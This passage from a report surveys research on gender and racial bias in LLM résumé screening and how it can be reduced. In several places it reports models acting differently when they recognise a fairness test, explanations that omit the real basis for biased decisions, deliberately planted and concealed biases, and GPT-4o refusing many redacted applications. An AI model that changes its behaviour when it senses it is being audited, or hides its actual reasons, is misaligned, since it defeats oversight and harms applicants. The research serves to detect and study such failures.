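A company can ask the model for a score, but the score may not be stable. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to rate Japanese résumés from 1 to 10. In one part of the study, they sent pairs of identically worded requests, using settings that should make a model's answers repeatable, but the two scores differed in 17% of pairs. Average scores also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 3.8 and the others between 6.5 and 7, so a pass mark of 6 that suited the others would fail most applicants under Claude.

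The result also depends on the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that the model Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates when the prompt was simple and 40% when it included realistic hiring details. A threshold chosen under one prompt could be badly wrong under the other.

A résumé may reveal someone's sex through their name, their email address, a pronoun or the name of a sports club, so there is no single column to delete.

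### Anthropic's instructions in 2023

The easiest layer to add is an instruction in the prompt not to discriminate. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an early test of this approach in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as whether to offer someone a job, approve a mortgage or grant parole. Yes was always the better outcome for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability that Claude 2.0 would answer yes.

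They compared groups by log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. A group's discrimination score is the difference between its log odds and those of a 60-year-old white man. If his chance of a yes is 50%, a group with a score of 1 has a 73% chance.

Without any added instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disadvantaged people over 60. The race and gender differences were generally smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating the person's race and gender. Emotional wording made the differences larger, and a formal bulleted list made them smaller.

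Two instructions worked especially well. One told the model that the law forbids considering protected characteristics. The other added that the profile included them only because of a technical quirk, and asked for the decision the model would make from a redacted version. Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, equivalent to a 54% chance instead of 50%. The new answers still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model was not simply answering everyone alike. But the questions had no correct answers, so the test could not show whether the decisions improved.

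### The same instructions with realistic details

Tamkin and colleagues described each person in a paragraph. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns. They tested four anti-bias instructions, including one from the Anthropic study, and averaged the results. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero, as earlier research had found.

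They then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In the top-10% test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.

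Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was the cause, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted it. The wording of the instructions was not an obvious cause either, since the instructions from Anthropic explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

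The study does not establish why the instructions stopped working. However, an instruction leaves the cues in the text, and nobody can test it with every combination of employer, job and résumé.

Later tests are no more encouraging. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave each of 60 résumés 12 male and 12 female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on the ten-point scale without an instruction and 0.14 points higher with one, a change so small that it could be due to chance. They tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might have worked better.

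Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that instructions reduced the average differences between groups but moved individual answers further from those the model gave without race or gender information. They adapted 65 of the Anthropic scenarios and wrote a blinded version of each that left out race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blinded answers by an average of 3.85 on the log-odds scale with no instruction, 4.85 when the prompt told it not to discriminate, and 9.24 when the prompt, much like one that had worked in 2023, asked what it would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender.

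### Removing the cues

A redaction layer deletes identifying details before the model receives the application. When Hoffstedde and colleagues used software to replace each candidate's name with a placeholder, the advantage for women almost disappeared. This was inevitable because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

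Real résumés contain cues to ethnicity and gender besides names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote a résumé without a name for each of 100 job adverts in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two genders. Models identified the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Languages revealed ethnicity, and activities and hobbies revealed gender. Human volunteers did about as well, so removing names may not hide ethnicity and gender from human reviewers either.

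The 18 models also treated the versions differently, although the qualifications were the same. When each version competed against a résumé without the added details, the best-treated group's win rate was on average 6.5 percentage points higher than the worst-treated group's. Versions associated with Chinese and white men generally did best, and those associated with Malay and Indian candidates did worst. Asking for a short explanation before the decision raised the average gap to 7.2 points, though the effect varied between models. The added details were deliberately stereotypical, so these figures show that the models can respond to such cues but don't measure the gap among real applicants.

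An employer could delete languages and hobbies too, but a language may be useful for the job. Each further deletion risks removing something a good candidate would want the employer to know.

Christian and Mazor tested a different use of redaction, in which a model can send a redacted application to a fresh copy of itself and see the copy's answer. When the researchers supplied a properly redacted version, both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and the significant group differences disappeared. The models did not reliably redact applications and query a copy on their own. Even when instructed to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 queried a copy only 24% of the time, and a third of those requests still contained gendered pronouns. A company could instead redact every application itself and use only the model's answer to the redacted version.

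Another option is to take the decision away from the language model. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), the model only extracts facts from the application, and a fixed set of rules makes the decision. The study used 3,000 invented cases to test whether decisions changed when researchers swapped names, credentials or positive and negative wording. Across nine models, fixed rules reduced the share of decisions that changed by a median of 49%. This design also restores a formula that a company can inspect and correct, but any bias in how the model extracts the facts will pass into that formula.

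### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove race and gender from the models' calculations. A language model represents each word or part of a word it processes as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks ran each model on the short Anthropic scenarios and averaged these numbers separately for texts about Black and white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that tracks race, and they found a direction for gender the same way.

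When the model later reads a résumé, the edit moves each list of numbers to a neutral position along that direction:

v′ = v − (a − b)u

Here v is the original list, u is the direction, a is the list's position along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose texts about white people average 4 and texts about Black people average 2. The midpoint is 3, so résumés at 3.8 and 2.1 both move to 3. The model can no longer use this direction to tell the two résumés apart, though race might still affect its calculations in other ways.

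In tests on four models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only cue was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college. The edit lowered the models' scores on a standard test of general ability by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. Under the realistic prompt, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral Small's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting bias, but that cannot fully explain Gemma's 13.5-point rise, because even closing a 12-point gap by raising one group to the other's level would increase the average by only 6 points.

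The edit seems to have narrowed Mistral's race gap mainly by lowering the acceptance rate for Black candidates. If the 11-point gap comes from the same runs, Mistral accepted about 45% of Black candidates and 34% of white candidates before the edit, and about 33% of each afterwards. The study had no data on which candidates deserved an interview, so it cannot show which acceptance rates were closer to right.

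The edit applies the same rule to everyone and needs no record of an applicant's race, so it seems to avoid the main legal objection to group thresholds. But it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent GPT or Claude do not have. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for bias between Black and white candidates and between men and women.

### Swapping names and comparing answers

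A company can also run each application through the model under two names and have a person review it if the answers differ, much like the per-decision audit that Barach proposed for ordinary models. Researchers have mostly used name swaps to measure average bias, but their results show the problems such a layer would have to handle.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white candidate. The table shows four of the models.

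| Model | Released | Accepted only the white candidate | Accepted only the Black candidate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 pairs | 443 pairs | 2.1 points, favouring white candidates |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | 0.6 points, favouring Black candidates |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | 0.1 points, not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | 1.6 points, favouring Black candidates |

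GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white candidates. The 13 newer models either favoured Black candidates or had no significant gap. A correction that raised Black applicants' results to offset GPT-3.5-turbo's bias would therefore have widened the gap in many later models, so a company would need to repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

GPT-5.4-mini had almost no average gap, yet its answers differed between the two names in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%. A layer that compared the answers in each pair would send all of these to a reviewer. Some of the differences may be random, since the same text can get different scores on different runs. The company would have to run each version several times to separate the effect of a name from chance.

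Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentFairBench* that they made this mistake too in an earlier draft. They compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same application. The spread of six random numbers is typically about 2.25 times the difference between two. If two identical runs typically differ by 2 points, scores for six names will typically spread over 4.5 points without any bias. They found a ratio of about 2.4 and treated it as substantial discrimination.

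More recent models may also respond differently when a test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. When they asked the models to rank four applications that differed only in the names, the models always declared a tie. Asked separately what such a request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, but only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality. Only the comparisons that disguised the test in this way gave useful information about ranking.

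In the disguised comparisons, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least as large as any the study measured for race or gender. An employer could reduce this effect by submitting the list in several orders.

These results are good news about bias under simple prompts, but they do not contradict Karvonen and Marks, who also found little bias until they added realistic details. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and only 12 basic profiles in each field.

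### Models that check other models

A second model can check the first one's explanation for signs of discrimination. Karvonen and Marks used GPT-4o this way, along with keyword searches, in settings where models' decisions showed significant gaps. They found no mention of race or gender in the explanations.

They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, and again found none. In one case, the model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams, on the grounds that skills from government work would transfer to the company. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because the experience was mostly in government. A checker that relied on explanations would have missed the bias in all 63 cases.

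*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more thorough checker that also tests the decisions. One language model reads a sample of applications and suggests characteristics that might affect the outcome. The system then rewrites many applications to add or remove each characteristic and compares the decisions. Another model checks whether the explanations give that characteristic as a reason. The system reports a bias if the characteristic significantly changes the decisions but the explanations rarely cite it.

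To measure how often the system missed a bias, the researchers planted biases in a language model, Gemma 3 27B. They told it to favour or disfavour certain characteristics, and to hide the bias in 40 versions and admit it in another 40. The system found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, a miss rate of 15%, and correctly identified the direction of each one it found. It missed the other six because the model reading the explanations misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as an admission of bias.

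The test doesn't show how often the system would wrongly flag a fair model as biased. The system correctly did not report the 40 admitted biases as hidden, but those models were biased too. Its statistical rules are meant to limit the risk of a chance finding to 5%, but they don't protect against a rewritten application that accidentally changes something besides the characteristic being tested. An automatic quality check rejected 42% of the suggested characteristics for reasons like this, but some faulty ones may have passed.

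The model that reads explanations agreed with human judgements on 84 of 100 samples. It sometimes treated a mere mention as a reason, for example when Grok 4.1 Fast noted an applicant's heritage and called it irrelevant. Checking models can have other weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong models used to judge other models' answers are easily swayed by irrelevant features.

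The checker finds patterns across hundreds or thousands of applications. It can warn a company that its model favours one group, but it does not correct the decisions or identify which rejected applicants would have been accepted without that bias.

### From the laboratory to real applicants

A layer that does well in the laboratory is worth trying, but it may not work on real applicants. Pymetrics trained models much simpler than language models under constraints meant to avoid adverse impact, and gaps still appeared for some jobs. Companies also have reason to be cautious about what vendors tell them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Raghavan and colleagues, which found that hiring vendors often lacked evidence for their claims about reducing bias.

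The studies also leave out the recruiter who reads the model's answer. If recruiters follow biased advice as closely as people did in the University of Washington experiment, they will correct little of the bias that a layer misses.

A company could get better evidence by running its system, with its actual prompt, on the same incoming applications with and without the layer, and by separately assessing a sample of the applicants.

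Litigation may also produce some evidence. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, a maker of screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims were true, but the case could reveal data on how the software treated real applicants.
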